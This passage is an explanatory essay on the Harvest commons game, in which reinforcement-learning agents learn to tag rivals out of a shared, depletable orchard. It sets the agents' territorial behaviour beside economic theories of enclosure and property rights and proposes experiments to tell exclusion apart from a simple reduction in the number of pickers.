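# Territory and exclusion among learning agents that share a depletable resource

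## The shared orchard and the beam that removes rivals

The commons game is a computer simulation of a shared orchard. Twelve learning programs move about a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back only where there are other apples nearby, so a group that picks too fast can leave the ground bare. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) to study how self-interested learners use a shared resource that they can deplete. Learners can also fire a beam that temporarily removes whoever it hits from the game.

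In a typical episode from one of their experiments, most of the map is bare. Apples still grow in the lower left corner, where one agent harvests slowly enough for them to return and uses its beam to keep the other eleven agents away. Those eleven have no beam in this version and are left with the ground they have already stripped. The result looks much like a fenced field beside an overgrazed common, though it would take evidence to show how far the similarity goes.

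### A resource that is hard to fence

An orchard open to everyone is a common-pool resource. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, in *The Drama of the Commons*, define this as a resource where keeping people out is costly and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the rest. Fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing pastures are examples. Economists class scientific knowledge as a public good instead, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else.

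The definition does not specify who governs the resource. A fishery can belong to a state, a company or a village, or it can be open access, meaning that no rules limit who comes or how much they take. Dietz and colleagues recount that many governments took over forests and pastures in the 1960s and 1970s but lacked the staff to watch them, so land the state legally owned was often open to anyone in practice.

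How hard it is to keep people out depends partly on technology. Closing off rangeland was very expensive before barbed wire, which made it more feasible. The beam in the commons game serves the same purpose, but unlike a fence, it works only when an agent aims and fires it.

Renewable resources have a stock and a flow. In the orchard, the stock is the apples now hanging and the flow is the new apples that appear at each step. Picking an apple lowers the stock, which reduces the flow. The picker gets the whole apple, but everyone who would have harvested there later shares the loss of regrowth.

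### Agents that learn from reward

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, and a reward is a signal about how well it is doing. Reinforcement learning is "learning to behave more successfully given this signal" (ACM, 2025). Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it tries actions and comes to favour those that have led to more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

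An episode is one complete run of the game. The map then returns to its starting state, with the apples restored. An agent keeps what it has learned but has to take its corner again in the next episode.

Each agent in the commons game learns from its own experience, using its own small neural network. The network estimates how much future reward each action will lead to, a technique called Q-learning. The agent either takes the action with the highest estimate or acts at random, and the share of random choices falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent during training. One of the eight possible actions fires the beam, so even at the end of that schedule an agent fires by chance about once every 80 steps, and some of the tagging in any training run is noise.

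The agents also discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple 25 steps from now is worth about 78 per cent of an apple now, and one 100 steps from now about 37 per cent. An agent that leaves an apple on the tree so that more will grow gives up a reward now for discounted rewards later, and the next agent that walks past may take the apple.

### The rules

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, every agent in play picks one of eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, turn left, turn right, fire the beam, or stand still. An agent can see 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, but nothing behind it. Each agent appears blue in its own view and red in everyone else's, so it cannot tell its rivals apart by sight.

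The beam is 5 squares wide. Perolat and colleagues give its length as 20 squares in their general description but as 10 for the run that produced their main training curves. Any agent in its path leaves the game for 25 steps. Neither the shooter nor the target receives any direct reward or penalty, but the target misses 25 steps of picking, and the shooter spends time chasing and aiming that it could have spent picking apples. Any benefit to the shooter comes from the apples that the absent rival would have taken.

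In earlier experiments, human players could pay a fee to fine someone else, which lowered that person's score. Perolat and colleagues argue that the beam is more realistic because it acts inside the game and not only on the scores. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that published it, found this the least clear part of the paper. The reviewer asked why the beam was more realistic and not just a different set of incentives, and wanted a comparison with learning under explicit penalties. The objection seems right about realism, but the beam has a clearer advantage for studying territory, because it keeps a rival from staying on the patch and picking during the time-out, which a fine does not do.

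A hit from the beam removes a rival from the whole map, whereas a fence would only keep it off one patch and leave it free to harvest elsewhere. Tagging therefore also reduces the total number of agents harvesting. If the apples recover after a burst of tagging, the cause could be that agents guarded a border or that fewer agents were picking.

The regrowth rule makes the orchard fragile. At every step, each empty spot where an apple can grow has a chance of producing one, and that chance depends on how many apples are within a radius of 2 squares. The first two columns below give the rule. The other two are calculated from it, assuming the number of nearby apples stays the same.

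| Apples within radius 2 | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait | Chance of regrowth within 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 22% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 72% |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps | 93% |

An empty spot with five apples around it has a 0.1 chance of regrowth. If an agent picks one of the five, the chance drops to 0.05. If agents pick two more, it drops to 0.01, and once they take the last two, it is zero. A bare spot at the edge of a patch that still has apples can recover, because an apple may first return to a spot next to it. A patch with no apples left in reach stays bare until the episode ends.

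The last column gives a rough idea of what an agent can gain from a single hit. In a dense patch, 25 steps without a competitor is long enough for most empty spots to refill. That is usually too short a time in a patch that agents have picked down to one or two apples, so an agent that starts guarding late has much less to protect.

### Four numbers for a group

In a game like this, an agent can get better at picking while the group collects less, so no single agent's score reliably shows how the orchard is doing. Perolat and colleagues therefore use four metrics. In the formulas, $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $r_t^i$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, $R^i$ is that agent's return, or total reward over the episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average.

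Efficiency is the reward that the whole group collects:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

Dividing by $T$ turns the total into a rate per step. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), a study of reputation among agents in the same kind of orchard, divides by the number of agents instead. If twelve agents collect 1,200 apples in 1,000 steps, at one unit of reward per apple, the 2017 formula gives 1.2 and Wu's gives 100. Scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same scale.

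Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r_t^i > 0\right]$$

Steady picking through a 1,000-step episode gives a score of about 500, while steady picking that ends at step 200 because nothing is left gives about 100. The metric thus measures when the harvest happened, from which one can infer how long the resource lasted.

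The formula for $S$ averages over agents rather than apples, so an agent that picks three apples counts as much as one that picks three hundred. A single well-kept territory can therefore hold most of the harvest and barely move the group's score. Suppose one guard harvests steadily all episode while eleven other agents strip everything else by step 200. Then $S$ is $(500 + 11 \times 100)/12$, or about 133, which looks like a collapse. If the guard took 300 apples and the others took 20 each, averaging over apples would give about 331.

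Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of how unevenly a group divides a total:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N R}\sum_{i<j} \left|R^i - R^j\right|$$

The sum takes each pair of agents once, and $R$ is the group's total return. Suppose that four agents have returns of 310, 30, 30 and 30. The leader differs from each of the others by 280, and the others do not differ among themselves, so the sum is 840. The total return is 400, which makes the denominator $4 \times 400 = 1{,}600$. The Gini coefficient is therefore 840/1,600, or 0.525, and equality is $1 - 0.525 = 0.475$. Equality is 1 when all returns are equal. Its lowest possible value is $1/N$, when one agent takes everything, which is about 0.08 for twelve agents. Equality does not depend on the size of the harvest. Four agents with 3 apples each score 1, as do four agents with 300 each, so equality can be high even in a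 ruined orchard.

Peace is the average number of agents in play:

$$P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{T}$$

Here $D$ is the total number of steps that all agents spend in time-out during an episode. With twelve agents and no hits, $P$ is 12. Each hit removes 25 agent-steps, which lowers $P$ by 0.025 in a 1,000-step episode. A hundred hits lower it to 9.5, and 240 hits halve the number of agents in play. Missed shots don't change $P$, so a guard whose rivals have learned to stay away could hold a territory while the peace score stays nearly perfect.

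"Peace" also measures the effective population, the average number of agents able to harvest at a given moment, though its name suggests a social good. When peace falls, pressure on the apples also falls because fewer agents can pick them.

Researchers still use the game and its metrics, mostly under the name Harvest, but they change the settings freely. Wu keeps the four metrics but uses ten agents, each of which sees 5 squares in every direction. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) keep twelve agents, the 25-step time-out and no reward for tagging. They shorten the episode to 250 steps, shrink the view to 7 by 7 squares and subtract 0.01 from every agent's reward at each step. In a version from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five agents are told in writing that an eaten apple grows back only while there are other apples nearby, and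 that nobody gains or loses points from a zap.

Steady picking gives a sustainability score of 125 in a 250-step episode, but in a 1,000-step episode the same score suggests that the orchard was bare early on. A narrower view or a shorter beam changes how much ground one agent can guard.

### Control and property

De facto control depends on what an agent can do, and the agent in the corner has it as long as its beam keeps the others out. A property right is a claim that others recognise and that someone besides the holder, such as a court or a village council, may enforce.

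One claim about learned territories is that exclusion restores sustainability but reduces equality. The four metrics bear on this directly, but a fair test has to separate guarding a patch from reducing the number of agents, and the beam does both at once. A second claim is that the territories are a real analogue of property. The metrics are of little help here because none of them measures whether any agent recognises another's claim. Perolat and colleagues put "privatized" in quotation marks when they describe the guarded corner.

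## What economic theory predicts about exclusion

An agent that guards part of the orchard gains little unless it also leaves some apples uneaten so that more can grow. Whether it benefits from leaving them depends on how likely a rival is to take them first. For a small enough patch, simple arithmetic gives the probability above which the agent does better to eat the apples immediately.

### A patch of five apple sites

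Consider a patch of five apple sites in the shape of a plus sign, with one in the middle and one on each of its four sides. Each site is within 2 squares of every other, so under the regrowth rule the chance that an empty site refills depends on how many apples the whole patch still holds. The patch's growth is that chance times the number of empty sites. An agent that picks each new apple as soon as it appears can collect that amount for as long as the patch survives.

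| Apples left uneaten | Empty sites | Chance that each refills per step | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | none to refill | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The highest steady yield is 0.10 apples per step, reached by leaving three apples uneaten. A full patch grows no new apples because there is no room for them.

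Suppose an agent finds three apples in the patch. It can eat them all, which is worth about 3, and leave the patch bare for the rest of the episode. Or it can keep the three and live on the regrowth. Let $q$ be the chance at each step that a rival strips the patch. The value of restraint, $V$, is this step's growth plus the value of being in the same position at the next step, discounted by 0.99 and counted only if the patch is still there:

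$$V = 0.10 + 0.99(1-q)V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{0.10}{1-0.99(1-q)}$$

With no rivals, $V$ is 10, more than three times what the agent gets by eating everything. $V$ falls to 3 when $q$ reaches about 2.4%, meaning a rival strips the patch after about 42 steps on average. Above that rate, the agent does better by eating the last three apples itself.

If eleven rivals come and go independently, each needs to strip the patch only about once every 460 steps for the combined chance to reach 2.4% per step. One agent's restraint doesn't lower the risk from the other eleven, who are as likely to turn up as before. Perolat and colleagues make the same point about common-pool resources in general, where an agent that understands the problem still cannot escape it alone.

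They also trained a single agent by itself on a small map where even an agent moving at random sometimes eats every apple. The trained agent learned a policy close to the best possible one, so these learners can find the sustainable policy when no other agents interfere.

Besides eating everything or keeping three apples, an agent can eat two and live on what grows around the last one, which yields 0.04 a step.

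| Chance per step that a rival strips the patch | Keep three apples | Eat two, keep one | Eat all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 2% | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 3% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3 |

Between about 2% and 3%, thinning the patch to one apple is better than both alternatives. A moderately threatened agent might therefore thin its patch without destroying it.

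Exclusion works in this example by lowering $q$. If guarding the patch cuts $q$ from 5% to 1%, the value of keeping three apples rises from 1.7 to 5.0, and keeping three becomes the best choice. Guarding is still better than stripping the patch if the guard loses less than 0.04 apples a step to chasing and aiming. But $q$ also falls if time-outs merely leave fewer rivals around, and the calculation for the patch is the same either way.

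The example is simplified. Real patches have neighbours, which can reseed them and give an agent somewhere else to pick. The agents do not calculate $V$ and have to learn by trial and error that waiting is worthwhile. Most importantly, $q$ depends on what the rivals have learned, and it probably rises with the number of visible apples, since a full patch is worth raiding. The example also ignores the end of the episode. With 35 steps or fewer to go, even a lone agent would gain by eating everything, although agents that see only the map around them cannot tell how many steps remain.

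### Who gains when the land gets an owner

Economists usually describe the same problem as crowding. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, restates a model by the economist Steven Cheung in which miners keep arriving at a goldfield until none of them earns more there than in an ordinary job. Suppose that each picker on a plot takes home 12 apples a day, minus one for each picker on the plot. Four pickers get 8 each and eight pickers get 4 each, so both groups harvest 32 in total.

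Under open access, people deciding whether to join compare their share of the harvest, the average product, with what they could earn elsewhere. If other work pays 4 apples a day, people keep joining until eight pickers share a harvest of 32. An owner who hires pickers compares the wage with what each extra picker adds to the harvest, the marginal product. The fourth picker adds 5 apples and the fifth adds only 3, so at a wage of 4 the owner stops at four. The harvest is still 32, but the owner keeps 16 of it as rent, the income left after paying the pickers. The other four people earn 16 elsewhere, so total income is 16 apples higher than under open access, where crowding eliminates the rent.

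Nobody loses in this version, because anyone who leaves the plot finds work at the same pay. Weitzman (1974), in *Free Access vs Private Ownership*, concluded that in the more general case former users lose if an owner takes over, pays them no compensation and hires some of them back. *The distributive impact of privatization*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives a shorter proof. Average product falls as more people work the resource, so marginal product is always below it. Under open access, workers earn the average product, but a competitive owner pays them the marginal product. If people will supply more labour only for higher pay, both the number employed and the pay of each must fall under the owner.

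In the example, suppose that six people could earn 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apples a day elsewhere. Under open access, all six come to the plot and earn 6 each. An owner hires the four who could earn least elsewhere at a wage of 4, and the other two leave to earn 5 and 6.

| Other work | Who controls the plot | Pickers | Harvest | Earned elsewhere | Total | Share of the original pickers | Share of the owner |
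|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everyone 4 | Nobody | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Pays everyone 4 | One owner | 4 | 32 | 16 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Pays from 1 to 6 | Nobody | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Pays from 1 to 6 | One owner | 4 | 32 | 11 | 43 | 27 | 16 |

In the second case, ownership raises total output from 36 to 43, but the former users' income falls from 36 to 27. The owner could pay them the 9 they lost and still gain 7, but the model does not require this. In a passage quoted by FAO, Weitzman concluded that people without property may have good reason to oppose such a change "unless they get a specific kickback in one form or another".

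Baker and Conning (2026), in *A Model of Enclosures*, recover his result as a special case of a more general model. The special case assumes that fencing costs nothing, fenced land is no more productive than open land, nobody regulates the commons and nobody compensates the people displaced. Relaxing the assumption about productivity can reverse the conclusion. In their model, workers receive the entire harvest on an open commons but only a share of it once all the land is private. If that share is two thirds, workers gain from enclosure only if it makes the land more than one and a half times as productive. An abstract by de Meza and Gould (1987) reports several other cases in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off, even without compensation.

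Open access may not lead to overuse of poor sites. *Free access vs private ownership* (de Meza and Gould, 1985) reports that Weitzman established overuse for sites of average or better quality, but that the result for poor sites could go either way. Pickers who are free to go anywhere may crowd the best patches and leave a poor one nearly empty.

Exclusion is harsher in the orchard than in Weitzman's economy in one respect, because a guard hires nobody and the agents it drives off can only pick elsewhere in the orchard. How much they lose depends on what they would have collected without exclusion. If everyone would otherwise have stripped the corner early on, the agents shut out of it lose only their share of a short harvest.

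### Fences that cost more than they add

In Weitzman's model, the owner gets exclusive control at no cost. De Meza and Gould (1992), in *The Social Efficiency of Private Decisions to Enforce Property Rights*, account for the cost of keeping people out and show that even in a perfectly competitive economy, owners may exclude people more or less than is efficient.

The last two rows of the table show how owners can spend too much on exclusion. Ownership is worth 16 to the owner but adds only 7 to total output, because the other 9 comes out of the former users' income. Suppose a fence costs 12. The owner builds it and is 4 better off, but total output net of the fence falls from 36 to 31. At any cost between 7 and 16, the owner gains by building and net output falls. An owner who had to compensate the former users would build only if the fence cost less than 7.

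Baker and Conning's model includes de Meza and Gould's as another special case and shows where the private and social gains from enclosure differ. Someone considering enclosing land compares the rent it would bring with the cost of the fence. That comparison leaves out the rent that present users draw from the land, which encourages too much enclosure. It also leaves out the gain when workers move from a crowded commons to more productive land. Workers capture some of that gain in higher wages, so the fence may not be worth building even for an encloser who would greatly improve the land.

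When fencing does little to raise productivity, each enclosure makes the next more profitable. The people it displaces crowd onto the remaining open land and earn less there, so they accept lower wages, which raises the rent on every enclosed plot. If workers receive two thirds of output on private land and fencing adds nothing to productivity, Baker and Conning's rent formula implies that the first plot enclosed earns four ninths as much as the last. If the cost of fencing a plot falls between those two rents, nobody profits from enclosing while all the land is open, but everybody does once the others have enclosed. The same land can therefore stay wholly open or become wholly private. Full enclosure in this case adds costs but no output, and Baker and Conning call the result a "tragedy of enclosure".

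Tagging in the commons game has both side effects described in the economic model. An agent that tags a rival does not bear the rival's loss. It also does not capture all of the benefit, because removing a rival reduces the pressure on apples everywhere, which can help every agent still in play. Self-interested agents could therefore tag too much or too little for the good of the group, and theory alone does not determine which.

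A guard that turns rivals away but leaves them active may make things worse for everyone else. Anderson and Bandiera (2005), in *Private enforcement and social efficiency*, model owners who buy protection against predators, and find that protecting rich properties deflects predators onto poor ones. In the orchard, agents kept out of a good corner would add to the pressure on the rest, so a healthy territory is weak evidence that the orchard as a whole is better off.

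### When exclusion becomes worth its cost

If keeping others out is costly, people should do it only when the resource is valuable enough. Demsetz made this argument in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). Kimbrough (2011), in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement*, quotes his rule that property rights develop "when the gains of internalization become larger than the cost". Internalizing a cost means making the person who causes it bear it. A hunter on open land ignores how his kills reduce what other hunters will find, but if he alone holds the land, he is the one who finds fewer animals next year.

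Demsetz's example was the fur trade on the Labrador Peninsula. European demand raised the value of hides, Indigenous people hunted more on land open to all, and exclusive hunting territories followed. Umbeck objected that a larger gain does not by itself produce a right, because establishing and defending the right may also take more effort. Richer land attracts more thieves, so its holder has to guard it more heavily, and people bargain harder over who gets which piece.

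His own model makes the condition explicit. Let the gain from exclusive rights equal the value of the resource, $v$, and let the cost of agreeing on them and enforcing them be $a + bv$, where $a$ is the cost of getting people together at all. Rights pay for themselves when

$$v > a + bv, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad v > \frac{a}{1-b}$$

With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.5$, the threshold is 20. If $b$ is 1 or more, no value is high enough. Umbeck's prediction that rights appear as a resource becomes more valuable depends on his assumption that costs rise more slowly than value.

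The rule should also work in reverse. In an article on the Black Death, Haddock and Kiesling describe how land lost value because so many of its workers died. Some private claims lapsed because they were no longer worth enforcing, and communities went on using part of that land informally as a commons.

Kimbrough notes that Demsetz's theory does not specify how people get from rising value to exclusive rights, and he built a simulation to explore how they emerge. His agents search a grid for a resource and differ in whether they invade others' claims, defend their own and help to defend their neighbours'. A majority of nearby agents settles each dispute, and the more successful types become more common over time. Claims were more secure where the resource was evenly spread. Scarcity made them much less secure, especially where yields varied widely, though one might expect scarcity to make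 claims more valuable and so more secure. Agents rarely defended anyone else's claim under any conditions.

### Shares set by force

Umbeck's *Might Makes Rights* (1981) takes up a question left open so far, who gets which piece of land, using the California gold rush as its example. The rush was close to a natural experiment in the absence of law. Umbeck's earlier article recounts that miners found gold in January 1848 and that on 12 February the military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights without replacing them. Until 1866 the miners were legally trespassers on federal land.

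A miner in that position will not accept a smaller share than he could take by fighting. Miners who know roughly how a fight would end can avoid it by agreeing in advance to the division it would produce. As Kimbrough summarises the argument, shares then depend on fighting ability and the productivity of the land. Equally strong miners should end up with claims that give the same return on a day's work. Their claims should be the same size if the ground is evenly rich. If it is not, claims on the richer ground should be smaller.

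Other historians of the gold rush doubt that the resulting claims were secure. Clay and Wright (2005), in *Order Without Law?*, find that the codes of the mining districts gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of claim holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation. They attribute these rules to the search for a few very rich deposits, because a miner who might soon want to take over someone else's claim had reason to keep that possible. McDowell (2024), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, describes the claims of 1848 and 1849 as barely more than rights of use, though both claim holders and claim-jumpers followed strict rules from the beginning.

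These objections weaken the claim that the gold rush quickly produced firm private property. They do less to weaken the claim that force shapes the initial shares. The claim about force is also the one that applies to the orchard, because agents there can use a beam to threaten and exclude one another but cannot meet to agree on a code.

### Predictions for the orchard

If exclusion protects apples by lowering $q$, a guarded patch should outlast an unguarded one even when the excluded agents keep picking elsewhere. If the guard loses its beam, agents should strip the patch again. If only the number of pickers matters, removing the same number of agents at random should preserve the apples just as well.

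Territories should be more common where patches are easy to guard, for example where a patch has one entrance instead of three. Biologists expect much the same of animals. The effect of richer patches is less certain, because they are more worth guarding but also attract more intruders.

Weitzman's argument is about what the excluded agents lose, which the equality metric cannot measure. Equality falls if a guard gets richer while the others get poorer, but also if everyone gains and the guard gains most. Measuring the loss requires comparing what the excluded agents collect with what they would have collected in the same orchard without exclusion.

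De Meza and Gould's analysis suggests an experiment that varies how many agents can tag. If agents tag too much when left to themselves, the group's harvest should be largest when some agents cannot tag, even though each of those agents would do better if it could.

Umbeck's theory implies that if only one agent has a beam, it should take far more than its share of the apples. Equally armed agents should end up with territories that yield similar amounts, so territories should be smaller where apples are dense. If one of these agents stays well ahead for a long time, something other than force must explain it, such as having learned to guard before the others did. If exclusion leads to more exclusion, as it does in Baker and Conning's model, training runs with identical settings could end differently, some with the whole map divided into territories and others with no territories.

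## Training runs in which every agent can tag

In their main experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents a tagging beam and trained them together on a large open map. One agent cannot clear this map of apples, but several harvesting at once can do so fairly easily. All twelve have the same abilities, so any division of the map has to come from what they learn.

The group did well at first, then began to strip the orchard in episode after episode, and later recovered as its members tagged one another increasingly often. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to tagging, which puts agents in time-out, where they cannot pick apples. Their explanation does not require any agent to hold a particular area.

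### How an agent learns to fire

An agent's network receives a colour image of the 420 squares in view. Two hidden layers of 32 units each turn the image into an estimated value for each of the eight actions. If each layer connects fully to the next, the network has about 42,000 adjustable weights. One conference reviewer of the paper by Perolat and colleagues doubted that this counted as deep learning and suspected that a linear approximation would have been enough.

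After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action closer to the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next view. The gap it tries to close is

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_b Q(o', b) - Q(o, a)$$

Here $Q$ is the network's estimate, $o$ is what the agent sees, $a$ is its action, $r$ is the reward, $o'$ is what it sees next, $b$ ranges over the actions it could take then, and $\gamma = 0.99$ is the discount factor.

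A shot earns no reward, so firing can have the highest estimated value only if the view after a hit is worth more than the view before it. Suppose an agent sees one apple and a rival standing closer to it. Its network estimates this view to be worth 0.5 if the agent doesn't fire, and the same view without the rival to be worth 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hit is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, so the agent should fire. The rival makes almost no difference in a full orchard. If the network estimates both views to be worth 5, a hit is worth 4.95, so the agent should keep picking.

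Agents get their first examples of what a hit can do from random actions. Even when only 10% of actions are random, twelve agents fire about 150 random shots in a 1,000-step episode, and some of these remove a rival when apples are scarce.

The network's only input is the current image, and it keeps no record of earlier ones. An agent can learn to fire at a rival near a sparse patch, but it cannot punish that rival for what the rival took earlier. Since all rivals look alike, it also cannot spare a neighbour that harvests with care. Agents in this game therefore learn to tag whoever is in the way, and it would be a mistake to interpret this as enforcing a rule.

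Each agent treats the other eleven as part of its environment, even though they are also learning and their behaviour keeps changing. This breaks Q-learning's assumption that the same action in the same situation always has the same range of consequences. Perolat and colleagues accept this because they want to describe how such learners behave together rather than find a method guaranteed to converge. The agents' behaviour might therefore have kept changing if training had continued.

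### From plenty to collapse and back

Perolat and colleagues call the first phase, which lasts until about episode 900, naïvety. The agents begin by acting at random and pick whatever apples they happen to step on. They harvest so inefficiently that the stock stays healthy, and the group's total is already close to its peak. They then learn to head for denser patches. They find no benefit in tagging and soon give it up, so peace rises. In a video of an episode recorded after 100 episodes of training, apples remain plentiful to the end.

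Early in training, the stock may stay healthy partly because tagging removes agents from play, and not only because the agents are clumsy. An agent that acts entirely at random fires on one step in eight, so twelve of them fire up to 1.5 shots per step between them. Some of those shots hit, so there are probably fewer agents in play at the start of training than a few hundred episodes later. The scheduled decline in random actions also affects the timing. Perolat and colleagues give the starting and final rates but not how long the decline takes, so it is hard to tell how much of the early change comes from the schedule and how much from learning.

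From about episode 900 to episode 1,500, the group is in the phase called "tragedy". Sustainability, which had already been slipping, drops sharply. The agents have become much better at picking, and each picks as fast as it can, so patches have no time to refill. At the lowest point, the group collects less than half as many apples per episode as it did when its members acted at random. In a video recorded after 1,100 episodes, the orchard is bare by about step 500.

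The third phase, maturity, starts at about episode 1,500. Agents first learn that tagging is useful when apples are very scarce, because it stops a rival from taking an apple they could take themselves. They then gradually start to tag when apples are more plentiful too. A likely reason is that a skilled rival can empty a full patch within a few steps, so agents learn to assign a lower value to a view of a full patch when a rival is beside it.

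Peace falls steadily through this phase while efficiency and sustainability climb. Both end slightly above their levels before the collapse, when the agents barely knew how to pick. In a video made after 3,900 episodes, the stock lasts the whole episode.

Perolat and colleagues plot equality for this run alongside the other three metrics but do not discuss the equality result. They use results from other maps to argue that exclusion makes outcomes less equal.

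Later researchers also saw the early success and the collapse. Selfish agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) do well at the start of training, but as they become more efficient, they exhaust the apples earlier and earlier in the episode. The recovery is less dependable. Neither Wu's agents without a reputation system nor the self-interested agents in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of multi-agent test environments, went on to harvest sustainably.

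### The same map without a beam

To check that tagging caused the recovery, Perolat and colleagues trained agents on the open map with the beam disabled. Final sustainability was considerably lower than with the beam, and agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. More practice at harvesting was evidently not enough to produce the recovery.

The worse result with the beam disabled is good evidence that the beam matters, but it does little to explain how. Disabling the beam keeps all twelve agents in play for the whole episode and also leaves them unable to defend a patch, and either change could account for the result. It also affects the beginning of training, when random shots would otherwise have removed some agents from play.

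It is hard to judge how repeatable the two sets of curves are. A reviewer asked how many runs the main curves average over and what the shading around them means, but Perolat and colleagues did not add either detail to the published version. Two of the three reviewers asked for the code, but the published version links only to videos. Independent programmers have since rebuilt the game as *cpr appropriation*, with a deep Q-learning baseline and a switch that turns tagging off, so others can now repeat the comparison in a close copy of the game.

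Perolat and colleagues give two beam lengths, 20 squares and 10, so anyone who rebuilds the game has to choose between them. At a width of 5, the longer beam covers 100 squares and the shorter one 50, or about 24% and 12% of what an agent can see. The longer beam should hit more often and make a patch easier to guard, so the choice could change both the size of the recovery and its cause. Perolat and colleagues also describe episodes of 1,000 steps but refer to one of 1,100 when they discuss the collapse. This discrepancy matters less, though it changes the sustainability score for steady picking from 500 to 550. The rebuilt game uses a 10-square beam and 1,000-step episodes by default.

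### Fewer pickers or guarded ground

Perolat and colleagues argue that the group recovered from the tragedy of the commons because tagging reduced the effective population, the number of active agents, below what the orchard could support.

If an agent is hit after every $a$ active steps and each hit removes it for 25 steps, it spends $25/(a+25)$ of its time out of play. With $a = 50$, that is a third of the time, so twelve such agents do as much harvesting as eight that are never hit.

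| Active steps between hits | Time spent in time-out | Average number in play, out of 12 | Hits per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 10% | 10.8 | 48 |
| 100 | 20% | 9.6 | 96 |
| 50 | 33% | 8 | 160 |
| 25 | 50% | 6 | 240 |

Whether cutting the number of agents in play from twelve to eight is enough depends on how fast the apples grow back. Suppose the five-site patch from the previous section starts full, each agent visits once every 240 steps, and every visitor takes two apples and leaves. Visits are then about 20 steps apart with twelve agents in play and about 30 steps apart with eight.

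Each of the two empty sites has a 0.05 chance of refilling per step. The chance that both have refilled before the next visitor arrives is 41% after 20 steps and 62% after 30. The chance that neither has refilled is 13% after 20 steps and 5% after 30. If neither has refilled, the next visitor leaves a single apple, and each empty site then refills at a fifth of the earlier rate. Removing a third of the pickers lengthens the wait between visits from 20 steps to 30, which cuts the risk of this by more than half, even though no agent is guarding the patch or picking with more restraint.

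Thinning alone could therefore produce a recovery, and the fall in peace is consistent with it. If agents had settled into territories and learned to stay out of one another's areas, they should have hit each other less often and peace should have risen again. Instead, peace kept falling while the harvest grew. But this evidence for thinning is weak, because constant fighting over borders would also lower the peace score, and because Perolat and colleagues never measured how many skilled pickers the open map can support.

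The agents in this run may also have been removing rivals where those rivals did the most damage, without any agent staying to defend the area. They first learned to tag where apples were scarce, and tagging an agent about to take a patch's last apple saves far more apples than tagging one in a full patch.

Removing agents at random, as the previous section suggested, could separate these explanations. A researcher would record how many agents are in time-out at each step of a mature episode, then train a new group with no beam and remove the same number of agents at random. If the apples ran out sooner than they did with the beam, that would show that it matters which agents the beam removes and where. In a second test, a hit could move its target to a distant part of the map, where it could keep picking apples. All twelve agents would stay in play, so any remaining benefit would have to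 come from keeping rivals away from particular patches.

The comparison with explicit penalties that a reviewer wanted would have helped here too. Fined agents stay in the orchard, so a recovery under fines could not result from having fewer agents there. The later version of the game in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a beam that imposes fines. Firing it subtracts 1 from an agent's reward, and being hit subtracts 50, the reward from 50 apples. Public code for that version exists, but the reviewer's comparison would also require a run with time-outs and otherwise identical rules.

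A record of where each agent picks apples would show whether agents hold territories. One could divide the map into patches and calculate the share of each patch's apples picked by its most frequent picker. If twelve agents roam freely and pick equally, that share should be not much more than a twelfth. In a territory it should be close to one, at least for long stretches of an episode. One could then compare patches at moments when the same number of agents is in play. If patches with a regular occupant still hold more apples than the rest, having fewer agents in play cannot be the whole explanation. Perolat and colleagues report no such measure for the run in which everyone can tag.

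### What an agent gains by tagging

A training curve also doesn't show whether an agent or the group would be better off if the agent had no beam. To examine this, Perolat and colleagues used a kind of graph from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) studied choices between two options where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. He opens with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the other players did, though many would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one.

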